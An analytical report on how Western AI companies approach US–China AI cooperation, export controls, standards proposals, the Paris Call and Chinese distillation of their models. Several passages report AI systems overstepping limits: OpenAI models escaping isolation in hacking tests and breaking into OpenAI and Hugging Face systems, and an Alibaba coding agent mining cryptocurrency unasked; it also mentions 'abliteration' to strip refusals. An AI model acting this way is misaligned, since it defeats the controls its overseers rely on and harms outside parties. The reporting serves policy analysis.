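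OpenAI favored looser chip export controls than Anthropic did. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which had not yet been rescinded, let fewer than 20 countries import American AI chips without a cap. OpenAI wanted to add any country that committed to "democratic AI principles", and called this commercial diplomacy. Anthropic wanted tighter caps on the middle tier of countries and a ban on selling China the H20 chip. Both companies hoped to keep China behind, but Anthropic mainly wanted to deny it compute, while OpenAI wanted other countries to adopt American AI before they adopted Chinese AI.

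OpenAI's approach also enlarges its own market. In May 2025 it began OpenAI for Countries, a programme that helps governments build data centres, and announced the first project in the United Arab Emirates. The UAE is a federation of hereditary monarchies, so "democratic AI" evidently describes where the technology comes from more than who buys it.

OpenAI also cited the rivalry in domestic policy debates. In August 2025 it wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asking him to align the state's AI rules with federal standards. It told him that companies in "communist-led" China were unlikely to obey American state laws and would gain if a patchwork of them slowed their American competitors. That October, in another submission to the White House, OpenAI (2025) said the American lead ensures that AI will benefit "as many people as possible, not just a few".

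### An opening for China

On May 13, 2026, with a Trump–Xi summit in the news, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, briefed reporters in Washington. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that he suggested the United States use its lead in AI to create a global governance body in which countries "including China" could take part. The body might resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, to which China belongs. Lehane thought AI went beyond the usual trade issues, but that September the two governments made it part of their trade talks.

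This was the 2023 idea, except that Lehane treated the American lead as a reason Washington could now set the terms, much as Anthropic did in its policy paper the following day.

Altman gave more detail in the Financial Times on July 1, proposing a US-led forum of government representatives, independent experts and others (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It would set safety standards, provide impartial analysis of AI's capabilities and risks, and act as a check on AI companies, whose commercial rivalry he thought could lead to "unsafe racing". Countries and companies that took part and followed the rules would get access to the technology.

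Amodei had proposed a similar bargain in June, but with the stricter condition that members reject AI-powered repression. Altman's rules, as SiliconANGLE reports them, concern safety, so the Chinese government could in principle follow them without changing how it governs. But a Chinese member would not receive much unless the US relaxed the laws that keep the best chips from Chinese companies and OpenAI stopped blocking Chinese users.

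### The agreement "like a one-page document"

Altman made his most ambitious proposal in an interview with Fortune's editor-in-chief on September 11, 2026. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned publicly, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) reports that Altman called OpenAI's planned stock market listing "ill-timed" given the safety concerns and postponed it until 2027. He also said he would have no problem disappointing his investors if he had to pause or stop development.

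Shontell asked whether slowing down for safety could extend to the competition with China. Ma (2026), in *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize*, gives his answer at length. Altman started from two fears. Each government worries that the other will build superintelligence first and gain enormous power over it. Each should also worry about losing control of its own AI while trying to win. He thought an agreement had to deal with both, and he outlined these terms:

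- Neither country takes more than a certain level of risk of losing control of AI in order to beat the other.
- Both follow common rules on development, testing and the monitoring of alignment, and nobody proceeds until they have met them.
- The two countries, or an international body, oversee the process, to catch cheating and to stop one country "running away" with too much power.

Under the agreement, Altman would prohibit going ahead without passing the tests, but would not ban any particular kind of AI. When asked whether a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps upgrading itself, would be enough, he said it probably would not. He would also have settled for less, and said that shared standards and testing alone would be "a wonderful accomplishment".

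"I don't think this is hard," he said, as quoted in *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*. "This is like a one-page document." The promises would fit on a page, but to make them believable the two countries would also have to agree on questions such as what level of risk is too high, who measures it, whose inspectors see which models, and what happens to a country that cheats. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a few pages long and has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built a huge biological weapons programme. The later treaties that let Americans and Soviets count each other's nuclear missiles ran to hundreds of pages, including annexes.

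The promise to stop either country from pulling far ahead is also hard to reconcile with the rest of OpenAI's policy. In *Keeping America out in front on AI*, a newsletter piece also from 2026, OpenAI discusses how to maintain America's lead and hopes that American standards will become "a model for democracies around the world". A government cannot promise its rival that nobody will pull far ahead and also let its own lead grow without limit. It could perhaps keep a modest lead while both sides slowed down, but Altman would then be asking Xi to accept second place, which Xi might refuse.

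### The standards proposal of September 21

Nine days after the Fortune interview appeared, OpenAI published a more careful proposal, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. It came out on the Monday after Bessent and He Lifeng had discussed AI, three days before Trump received Xi at the White House. In it, OpenAI asked the United States to lead other countries in developing technical standards for frontier AI, with particular attention to recursive self-improvement (RSI).

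OpenAI uses the term recursive self-improvement (RSI) for AI systems that take over more and more of the work of developing their successors. In *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, Constantin (2026) explains the worry that people could end up responsible for research they no longer understand and cannot oversee. OpenAI pointed to one of its own accidents as a preview. During internal tests of hacking ability, with some safeguards turned down, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The company said RSI had not directly caused the incident.

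OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous RSI was not happening yet and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". But the same post lists "building an automated AI researcher" as part of the company's first goal, with people kept in the loop. OpenAI was therefore asking for standards on something it was already trying to build. Asking for them is responsible if they are strict, but the company also has a strong interest in what they permit.

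The work would run through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, together with national industry bodies and the AI safety institutes of other countries. Constantin lists three subjects for the standards:

- **Progress towards RSI**, including how much of the research inside an AI company the AI does by itself.
- **Human oversight**, including which automated research processes should trigger an immediate review by a person.
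- **Incidents**, with common severity levels and common ways of tracking and reporting them.

The incident standards are the part most likely to help the United States and China soon. Curi (2026) reported in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* that Bessent and He had discussed a system for warning each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Later that week their governments announced a channel for such warnings without saying which incidents qualified. A shared severity scale would let them define those incidents without showing each other how their models work. An OpenAI official told Curi that the standards should cover incidents in testing as well as in the outside world. The Hugging Face break-in shows why, since it was a testing incident that also affected the outside world.

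In other respects, OpenAI proposes much less in the plan than Altman had called for in Fortune. It stressed that the standards would not be licences, compulsory reviews before release or conditions for approval, and that each government would decide whether to put them into law. Altman had wanted rules that developers must satisfy "before anyone proceeds", with international oversight. OpenAI accepts more compulsion in the United States, where it supports, in its policy agenda, a federal law that would require the Center to evaluate the most capable models.

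### What role China would have

OpenAI named ten countries whose safety institutes could form the basis of the effort: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. China is not among them, partly because OpenAI built on an existing network of institutes that China had not joined. China does have a possible counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which several Chinese institutions set up in early 2025.

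OpenAI said that its proposed standards should not favour particular countries and that the work should consult developers of open models, many of whom are Chinese. So China could comment on the standards and later adopt them, but it has no assured part in writing them. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, called the plan a coalition, which is a fair description.

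OpenAI's comparisons suggest a more generous arrangement. The company pointed to aviation and financial stability as fields where countries share technical standards while keeping national authority. China belongs to the main international body in each, and a Chinese official, Fang Liu, ran the United Nations' aviation agency from 2015 to 2021.

Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards*, asked whether Beijing would be happy to let the United States define the standards. Beijing has reasons not to be, because the Center that would coordinate the work has published unflattering tests of DeepSeek's models and is part of the department that runs the chip controls. China also has an alternative in the World Artificial Intelligence Co-operation Organisation, which it formed with 28 other countries in July 2026, with headquarters in Shanghai. Two sets of standards, each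 with its own members, would be a poor basis for the agreement Altman wants.

Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy and a former senior Pentagon official, spoke about China the next day. She was "cautiously optimistic" about the United States working with it on AI and called communication between the two countries a "starting place", according to Capelouto (2026), in *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the US working with China*. Communication falls far short of shared rules and joint oversight, but it was closer to what the two governments went on to do that week.

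On September 23 Altman addressed the United Nations Security Council, of which China is a permanent member. He said that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable and called for global standards, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026). Amodei also called for global cooperation, and both men warned that people could lose control of AI and that it could fall into the wrong hands, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (ABC News, 2026).

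### The argument from mutual distrust

*Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* responds "If only" to Altman's claim that a deal would be easy. China has long avoided one-to-one negotiations in fields where it thinks it is behind, and it suspects that talk of AI safety is a pretext for keeping it there. Washington has always looked to AI for strategic advantage, while Beijing more often presents it as a source of economic growth. An American offer to limit everyone's AI can then look like an attempt to preserve America's lead.

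American officials also struggle to work out whom to negotiate with, because several Chinese agencies share responsibility for AI. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University thinks the Communist Party may set up a "leading group", the kind of committee it uses to centralise decisions across agencies. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University, expected little from the September summit beyond a statement of principles and possibly some sharing of information. Anything more concrete, he said, "might also need some accident or crisis".

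The disagreement is over who would write the rules and who would check compliance, not over whether Chinese experts think the danger is real. Xue Lan, who heads the Chinese state's expert committee on AI, has said that models should not be allowed to improve themselves continuously without human involvement, which is close to OpenAI's position. Alibaba has disclosed that one of its coding agents began mining cryptocurrency without being asked.

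Events have mostly supported the pessimists. The September summit produced a standing dialogue and the incident channel, which provide Baker's starting place and are slightly more than Jiang predicted. The only substantive point Bessent reported from Shenzhen in November concerned military decisions. Trump and Xi have not announced any shared tests that a model must pass or anything like joint oversight, so Altman's agreement does not exist.

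The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles despite deep distrust, so distrust alone does not rule out an agreement on AI. But each could count the other's missile silos by satellite. Satellites can't show what a data centre is training, so an AI agreement would need either inspectors or monitoring equipment that both sides trusted. Altman's one page would need many more pages to set out those arrangements.

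### A change of mind or a change of audience

OpenAI's staff kept talking about rivalry after September 2026, which suggests the company had not given up on it. On October 14 Sarah Friar, the finance chief, told a conference in Dublin that businesses using Chinese models should think about safety and security, and that for cybersecurity "you want to be on more Western models". In Global Times' *OpenAI CFO’s claim of cybersecurity risks about Chinese AI models* (2026), an unnamed Chinese expert replied that security depends on how a company deploys a model and controls access to it, and that Friar's remarks reflected commercial pressure. Global Times is a state newspaper, but OpenAI does have a commercial motive, and deployment does affect security. The expert did not mention that the model itself may contain hidden harmful behaviour, a risk that careful deployment reduces but cannot remove.

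In November the company hired Dan Driscoll, a former Secretary of the Army, to advise on national security. OpenAI said he would work with American allies and support "the buildout of democratic AI", the phrase it had used in 2025.

The audience explains more about why OpenAI's statements differ. Altman praised Chinese talent to Chinese researchers, and his company warned of the Chinese Communist Party when it wanted something from the White House. Friar was speaking to potential customers. Political timing mattered too, since Lehane talked publicly about Chinese participation just when Trump was dealing directly with Xi. But the audience doesn't explain everything. In a single 2024 article, published in a newspaper that American officials read, Altman wrote about both the contest with authoritarian AI and the need for dialogue with China.

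The record best supports the view that OpenAI has held both positions since at least 2024, perhaps since 2023, and has stressed one or the other depending on the audience and the moment. That makes OpenAI another case of conditional engagement. It also has many spokespeople with different jobs, so the finance chief may not have coordinated remarks made while selling software with the chief executive's remarks about Nobel prizes.

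OpenAI's proposals became more detailed in 2026 as it grew more worried about AI that improves itself. In a September policy post, it promised to press for compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". Altman and his co-founders had floated an early version of this in 2023, when they suggested a limit on capability growth. The newest idea, which Altman offered in an interview, is oversight that would stop either country from pulling far ahead. OpenAI left it out of its written proposal ten days later, either because it was never settled policy or because OpenAI thought Washington would refuse it.

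Better evidence would come from what OpenAI does when cooperation conflicts with its own interests. It could invite the Chinese association into the network of safety institutes, say which chip controls it would trade for a verified agreement, or offer to let a joint US–Chinese team test its models. Records of what its lobbyists asked for that September would also help. The clearest test may come if relations between Trump and Xi worsen, because a company that believes in Chinese participation would keep arguing for it even when Washington was unreceptive.

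## Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Mistral

The other large Western developers have written far less about China than Anthropic and OpenAI. Most of the evidence comes from interviews, lobbying documents and business decisions, and a chief executive's remark at Davos is not necessarily company policy. This distinction matters most at Google, where Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, talks about global rules while the company lobbies Washington about rules for American companies.

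### Google DeepMind

On February 4, 2025, Google rewrote its AI principles and dropped a promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, explained the new approach on the company's blog, where they described a global competition for leadership in AI and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". That statement is close to Amodei's view, but Hassabis and Manyika did not name China or say what a democratic lead would require, such as limits on chip sales.

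At the AI Action Summit in Paris a few days later, Hassabis sounded more worried about the competition. He told Axios (2025) that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe. He said rules would work only if most countries agreed to them, and that "it has to be international" because otherwise nations would compete. He offered no plan for reaching such an agreement and was discouraged by the world's record on climate change. The United States and Britain had just refused to sign the summit's statement.

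In March Google sent the White House its recommendations for the AI Action Plan. OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to amend the AI Diffusion Rule in opposite directions, but Google objected to the rule as a whole. According to Meyer, the company accepted the rule's security goals but complained of "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". Google is one of those providers, and caps on chip exports would have limited where it could build data centres, so its objection reflects its cloud business more than its position on China.

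In the same document, Google also asked Washington to establish an international norm under which only a company's home government could evaluate its models in depth. If the US and China both followed this norm, only American testers could evaluate Gemini in depth, and only Chinese testers could do the same for Alibaba's closed models. Any serious safety agreement would probably require each government to check the other side's work for itself, which the norm would prevent.

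Hassabis has generally thought the American lead is small. In February 2025 he called DeepSeek's model probably the best work he had seen from China, though he found no new scientific advance in it. In January 2026 he said China's technology was just months behind America's, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026), but he told CNBC that month that Chinese labs had yet to show they could invent something beyond the frontier.

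A short lead over China makes it harder for Western companies to slow down alone. Hassabis said in Davos that he would support a pause if his competitors joined in, but that it would be no use for one company, one country or even the whole West to stop unless the rest of the world agreed on at least some minimum standards. He is unlikely to have to act on this offer, since nobody expects every competitor to accept it. But his reasoning differs from Amodei's idea of using a lead to take more care. If China is only months behind, a lead allows only months of extra care, so Chinese participation becomes necessary.

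Hassabis and Amodei discussed this on stage, in a session that the World Economic Forum later released as a podcast. Hassabis named the United States and China as the main geopolitical competitors. He said an international understanding on matters such as minimum safety standards for deployment was "vitally needed", and that a slightly slower pace might be good. Amodei repeated that he could not slow down while adversaries carried on. If the United States stopped selling chips to those adversaries, he said, the competition would be between himself and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work it out. Hassabis did not mention chips when he described the rivalry between the United States and China, and he does not appear to have taken a clear public position on chip sales to China.

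In June, at a closed lunch during the G7 summit in Évian, Anthropic and Google DeepMind jointly called for a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules, according to two unnamed people cited in Constantin (2026), *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. China is not in the G7, and the lunch produced no binding commitments.

### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, gave his most detailed proposal. He wanted the United States to set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry-funded organisation that polices American brokers under government supervision. It would work like this:

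1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and updates them regularly. Any model that scores above certain thresholds counts as "frontier-class".
2. Developers voluntarily share such models for testing up to 30 days before release. The tests cover hacking, biological threats and signs of deception, among other things.
3. Once the tests have proved reliable, passing them becomes a condition for deploying a frontier model in the American market.
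4. If the danger grows, the body can coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs.

Hassabis hoped this American effort would become the starting point for shared international standards. He wrote of a "commercial and geopolitical race" and said the framework could apply to frontier models "no matter their country of origin", but he did not name China.

That phrase covers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Under the mandatory version, a Chinese company wanting to deploy a frontier model in the United States would first have to give it to an American body that works with federal agencies and the national laboratories. The Chinese government would have as much reason to object as the US government would if a Chinese state laboratory asked to examine Gemini, and it could cite the norm that Google had recommended 16 months earlier.

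ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* raises the concern that rivals, notably China, would have no clear reason to heed an American body. Hassabis offers two incentives, access to the American market and prestige. Prestige might work on a start-up that wants foreign customers. Market access is a weaker incentive for open-weight developers, because a developer in Hangzhou can publish its weights without selling anything in America. The market-access rule could still bind American cloud companies that host the model, but it could not stop people elsewhere from downloading it.

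This gap is serious because Hassabis warned in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that within 18 months, open models beyond any government's control could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities. He stressed that the big labs' closed models would be risky too, and his plan suits those much better. The slowdown has a similar problem, because it would face the objection he raised himself in January if only Western labs took part.

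Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly praised the plan, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent". They were endorsing outside tests of frontier models, which doesn't commit them to a view on China.

It is unclear how much the plan reflects Google's position. Axios called the essay a personal manifesto, and Hassabis published it under his own name. But the DeepMind Institute, Google DeepMind's outlet for essays on advanced AI, also published it, so the company at least accepts being associated with it. Hassabis spent months beforehand briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other labs, but Axios does not mention any Chinese officials among them.

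In September, Hassabis publicly backed Amodei's call for pacing (Parekh, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, 2026). On December 1, he endorsed remarks on AI by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, and called regulation and governance very important. *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported this under a headline about managing AI's risks globally, so at least some Chinese readers hear of him as a supporter of shared rules. Google itself does not appear to have asked either government for a US–China agreement. Its formal record consists of the 2025 statement on democratic leadership and the lobbying on exports.

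### Microsoft

Microsoft has a clearer company position on chips than Google, and a longer history in China. In February 2025 its president, Brad Smith, asked the Trump administration to let more countries import American AI chips without the Diffusion Rule's cap, but to keep the rule's requirement that the most advanced chips go only to data centres the US government had certified as secure. Meyer reports that Microsoft also wanted the Commerce Department to have more resources to enforce this requirement, so that Chinese companies could not rent powerful chips from small providers in Asia and the Middle East that asked few questions about their customers.

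The rule of November 2026 targets the same practice, so Microsoft identified a real gap early. Microsoft would also gain from closing it, because a business of its size can afford a certification process that would drive many small competitors out of the market. In November 2025 the company backed the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The bill would have helped keep chips from Chinese developers and given Microsoft earlier access to them. Congress left it out of that year's defence bill.

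Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate committee in May 2025 that the contest with China would depend mainly on whose technology the rest of the world adopted. He was describing a race, but one measured by customers rather than military power. At the same hearing, he said Microsoft barred its employees from using DeepSeek's app because data might go to China and propaganda might shape the answers. Yet that January, Microsoft had added DeepSeek's R1 model to its own cloud service, within days of R1 alarming American investors. The two decisions are compatible because customers who run R1 on Microsoft's servers send no data to DeepSeek. Microsoft also charges them for the computing. Smith said Microsoft had altered the model to remove harmful side effects, but he did not explain how.

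Microsoft also has a research laboratory in Beijing, which it opened in 1998 and now calls Microsoft Research Asia. Its staff produced some of the most influential work in computer vision. The New York Times reported in January 2024 that Microsoft's leaders had debated what to do with the laboratory as US-China tensions grew. They kept it open but barred its researchers from working on quantum computing, facial recognition or synthetic media, and did not let it hire students from universities with ties to the Chinese military. Smith defended the arrangement, saying that controls were critical but engagement was vital too. A few months later, the company offered several hundred cloud and AI staff in China the chance to move abroad.

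Microsoft has therefore been more open in practice to contact between researchers than Anthropic or OpenAI, neither of which has a laboratory in China. Running a laboratory takes more commitment than giving a speech, but it also helped Microsoft's business by giving it access to excellent engineers. The laboratory is little evidence of what Microsoft thinks the two governments should agree on. Smith and Nadella have supported international standards in general terms, but the company does not appear to have proposed a specific safety agreement with China.

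### Meta

Meta has contributed to the debate mainly by defending open-weight models. In a July 2024 essay accompanying a new version of Llama, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, answered critics who said that publishing powerful models would hand them to China. He argued that closing the models would not work, because China is good at espionage and a model's weights fit on a small drive. He said secrecy would mostly deprive American start-ups, universities and allies of good models, while a well-resourced adversary would get them anyway. He thought the United States would do better to build the strongest open ecosystem and have its leading companies work closely with the government.

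DeepSeek's success gave him a second argument. On an earnings call in January 2025, he said there would be one open standard for AI worldwide and that it should be American. The reasoning is commercial as well as political. Developers who build on a free model learn how it behaves and write tools for it, so they tend to stay with it. If American companies release no good free models, programmers in Nairobi or São Paulo will build on Qwen or DeepSeek instead. Their products would then carry a Chinese developer's choices about censorship and any hidden flaws in the model.

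The second argument is better because it depends only on people wanting cheap models that they can modify, and they plainly do. The first falls short because, although espionage may well succeed sometimes, publishing a model's weights gives them to everyone at once, including people who could never have stolen them. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers with links to the Chinese military had used an early Llama model to build a tool for military intelligence. Meta answered that the use broke its terms and that one outdated model hardly mattered compared with China's own investment in AI. A few days later Meta opened Llama to American national security agencies and their contractors, which its terms had prohibited.

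American open models also help Chinese developers compete. When DeepSeek released R1, it also published several smaller models, two of which it built by fine-tuning versions of Meta's Llama. Meta could count that as a success for the American standard, but its research had also improved DeepSeek's product range.

Meta's commitment to openness has weakened too. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open sourced, because of new safety concerns. The argument that open models counter Chinese ones applies only to models Meta publishes, so it now supports less of what the company does. Zuckerberg's views have been company policy in practice, because he controls a majority of the votes at Meta. His views on chip controls and official talks are harder to find. Meta did not publicise its recommendations for the AI Action Plan, and in July 2026 Axios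 heard that Zuckerberg was writing his own memo on regulation. He does not appear to have taken a clear position on a safety agreement with China.

### xAI

xAI's approach to China comes almost entirely from Elon Musk personally. He visited Beijing in the spring of 2023, shortly before he announced the company, and said afterwards that he had warned senior Chinese leaders that a digital superintelligence could end up in charge of China in place of the Communist Party. He thought the argument had made an impression on them. In July 2023 he told two members of Congress that China was interested in joining an international framework for regulating AI.

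Musk's argument appeals to the Chinese government's own interest, which is a sensible way to negotiate. Chinese leaders need only want to stay in power to accept it, even if they don't trust America or share its values. But there is little evidence that it worked. Musk also said he had learned that China would start regulating AI, but the Chinese authorities had published draft rules on generative AI that April, weeks before his trip. Those rules deal largely with content and companies' responsibility for it, not with loss of control.

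Britain invited China to its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, against the advice of some British politicians. Musk told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that the summit would be pointless without China. Few American executives have argued for including China so bluntly. Musk also has more to lose there than most of them, because his car company, Tesla, has a large factory in Shanghai, and he acknowledged in 2023 that he had interests in the country.

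In January 2026 Musk predicted that on current trends China would far exceed the rest of the world in AI compute, mainly because it is adding electricity so quickly. Anthropic also acknowledges that China has an advantage in electricity, but expects the shortage of chips to matter more. Musk praised Hassabis's plan in July and backed pacing in September. But xAI, which is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX, does not appear to have published a China policy on chip sales, research contacts or an agreement between governments.

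### Mistral

Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, said in Davos in January 2026 that it was a "fairy tale" that China lagged in AI, and suggested that the quality of Chinese open models was probably causing stress among American chief executives. In the same week, Hassabis said China was months behind. They may have disagreed partly because they had different models in mind. Mistral publishes many of its models, and Chinese developers were already extremely strong in open-weight models. Hassabis was comparing China with the best American models, which are mostly closed.

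Mensch also has reason to play down the American lead. Mistral sells itself to European governments and companies as a way to avoid depending on foreign suppliers, above all American ones. Buying European is a reasonable precaution if several countries can build good models, but it would be hard to justify if the best American models were far ahead. Mistral is less concerned with whether the US or China wins than with Europe having to choose between two foreign suppliers.

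Mistral's largest shareholder, the Dutch company ASML, makes machines that the most advanced chip factories need, and Anthropic wants allied governments to keep those machines from China. There is no sign that ASML's 2025 investment shaped what Mensch says, and Mistral does not appear to have taken a detailed public position on the controls.

### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, and announced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries as signatories: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. It also lists ten companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

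The list that the Dutch government posted the next day, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, without explanation. Google, Meta and xAI appear on neither list. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that China did not sign, and neither did the US government, although Bessent took part in the discussions.

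Signatories promise to work towards a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, and to share information about serious cyber incidents and failures of control. The developers among them also commit to:

- disclose what their models can do, along with their limitations and known risks;
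- support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk";
- keep a means of shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use.

The shutdown promise is the most concrete of these promises. The promise on independent testing gives companies wide discretion to decide that a test is not appropriate. The declaration sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk. Its wording also varies, with verification included among the urgent priorities in the French and Dutch governments' versions but not in the Canadian one.

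Signing the Paris Call is weak evidence that a company wants to work with China. The text does not mention China, and no Chinese company is on either list. The declaration relies on existing arrangements such as the international network of AI safety institutes, which China had not joined. A signatory can keep every promise in it while blocking Chinese users and lobbying for tighter chip controls, both of which Anthropic does.

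The absence of a signature is also weak evidence. Google and xAI did not sign, although Hassabis has argued for international minimum standards since at least February 2025 and Musk called Chinese participation essential in 2023. A company may decline to sign because it dislikes a liability clause or does not want to act before the US government does.

Parts of the declaration could still be useful in dealing with China. Signatories want to align how they classify incidents, which Washington and Beijing also need to do for their new incident channel to work. The developers also acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a technique that stops a model with public weights from refusing requests. This concerns DeepSeek and Alibaba at least as much as Mistral. The declaration was still open to new signatories when the Canadian government published it.

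## Disputes over copied and open-weight Chinese models

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cooperated against Chinese developers that they accused of copying their models through distillation. In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, a strong open-weight model, the three companies disagreed over a public letter on how Washington should treat such models. The disputes overlap because many of the accused labs also publish their models' weights, so a penalty for copying can also restrict open models.

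### The accusations

On February 12 OpenAI sent a memo about DeepSeek to the House select committee on China. According to a Bloomberg report in Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI and other US frontier labs". It had linked some accounts to DeepSeek employees, who disguised the source of their requests by sending them through third-party routers, services that pass requests on to a model. The employees had also written code to collect the answers automatically. OpenAI had been looking into DeepSeek's data since soon after R1 came out a year earlier, at first with Microsoft, and its countermeasures had evidently not stopped the practice. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The News International.

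Anthropic gave more detail on February 23. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused three Chinese labs of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

- DeepSeek held more than 150,000 exchanges. It had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, which can produce a signal for training another model. It also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and to compose politically safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders.
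- Moonshot held more than 3.4 million, mostly on coding, data analysis and tasks in which a model operates a computer or other tools. Later it tried to reconstruct the reasoning Claude goes through before answering.
- MiniMax, a developer in Shanghai, held more than 13 million, on coding and the use of tools. Anthropic noticed while this was still going on. When it released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

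Anthropic bans Chinese customers, so none of these labs could have signed up openly. According to Anthropic, they bought access from resellers that run large networks of fake accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it.

In June, Anthropic wrote to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee that operators affiliated with Alibaba had held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April 22 and June 5, through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. The number of exchanges was well above the total for the other three labs. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to a report carried by Euronext.

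OpenAI and Anthropic gave both commercial and safety reasons for their complaints. They said that a copied model picks up the original's dangerous abilities but tends to lose its safeguards. This is plausible, since a model trained only on Claude's answers to coding problems would not learn from Claude's refusals. But developers can add their own safeguards, so weak safeguards in some Chinese models are partly the developers' choice.

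### Sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in 2023. Its member companies agreed in March 2025 to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier AI, according to the forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*. The forum addressed the copying of models on the same day Anthropic published its accusations. Its *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) distinguishes "authorized" distillation, which the original model's developer permits, from the "adversarial" kind.

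On April 6, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three rivals were sharing information through the forum to help detect adversarial distillation. Sharing helps because a reseller spreads its accounts over several companies' services, so each company sees only part of the network. If OpenAI recognises a group of accounts, Google can look for the same people among its own customers. Anthropic had already said that industry partners helped confirm some of its findings.

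Antitrust law limits this kind of cooperation between competitors. RANE (2026) reported that, in the June letter that accused Alibaba, Anthropic asked Congress to clarify the antitrust rules so that American labs could share information about distillation. Anthropic also asked for tighter export controls on compute.

The arrangement's record so far is not encouraging. The campaign that Anthropic blames on Alibaba, the largest it had measured, began 16 days after Bloomberg's report and lasted more than six weeks. The companies may have stopped smaller campaigns that have not been made public.

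### What the account records can show

A single distillation request looks ordinary. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, which thousands of businesses might send. Such a prompt becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

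The Alibaba figures average about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or roughly 26 a day. A busy programmer could easily send more than that, so Anthropic has to look at groups of accounts. It searches for connections such as shared payment methods, matching internet addresses, and accounts that become active at the same time, then tries to identify who is behind them. It said that details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. In MiniMax's case, the timing fitted the company's published product plans.

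Anthropic's records, if it has described them accurately, are good evidence that people at the labs collected Claude's answers in bulk. Outsiders mostly have to trust that description because Anthropic holds the records. A bigger problem is that the records end when an answer leaves Anthropic's servers, so they cannot show which answers a lab used in training, how much its model improved, or who in the company approved the work.

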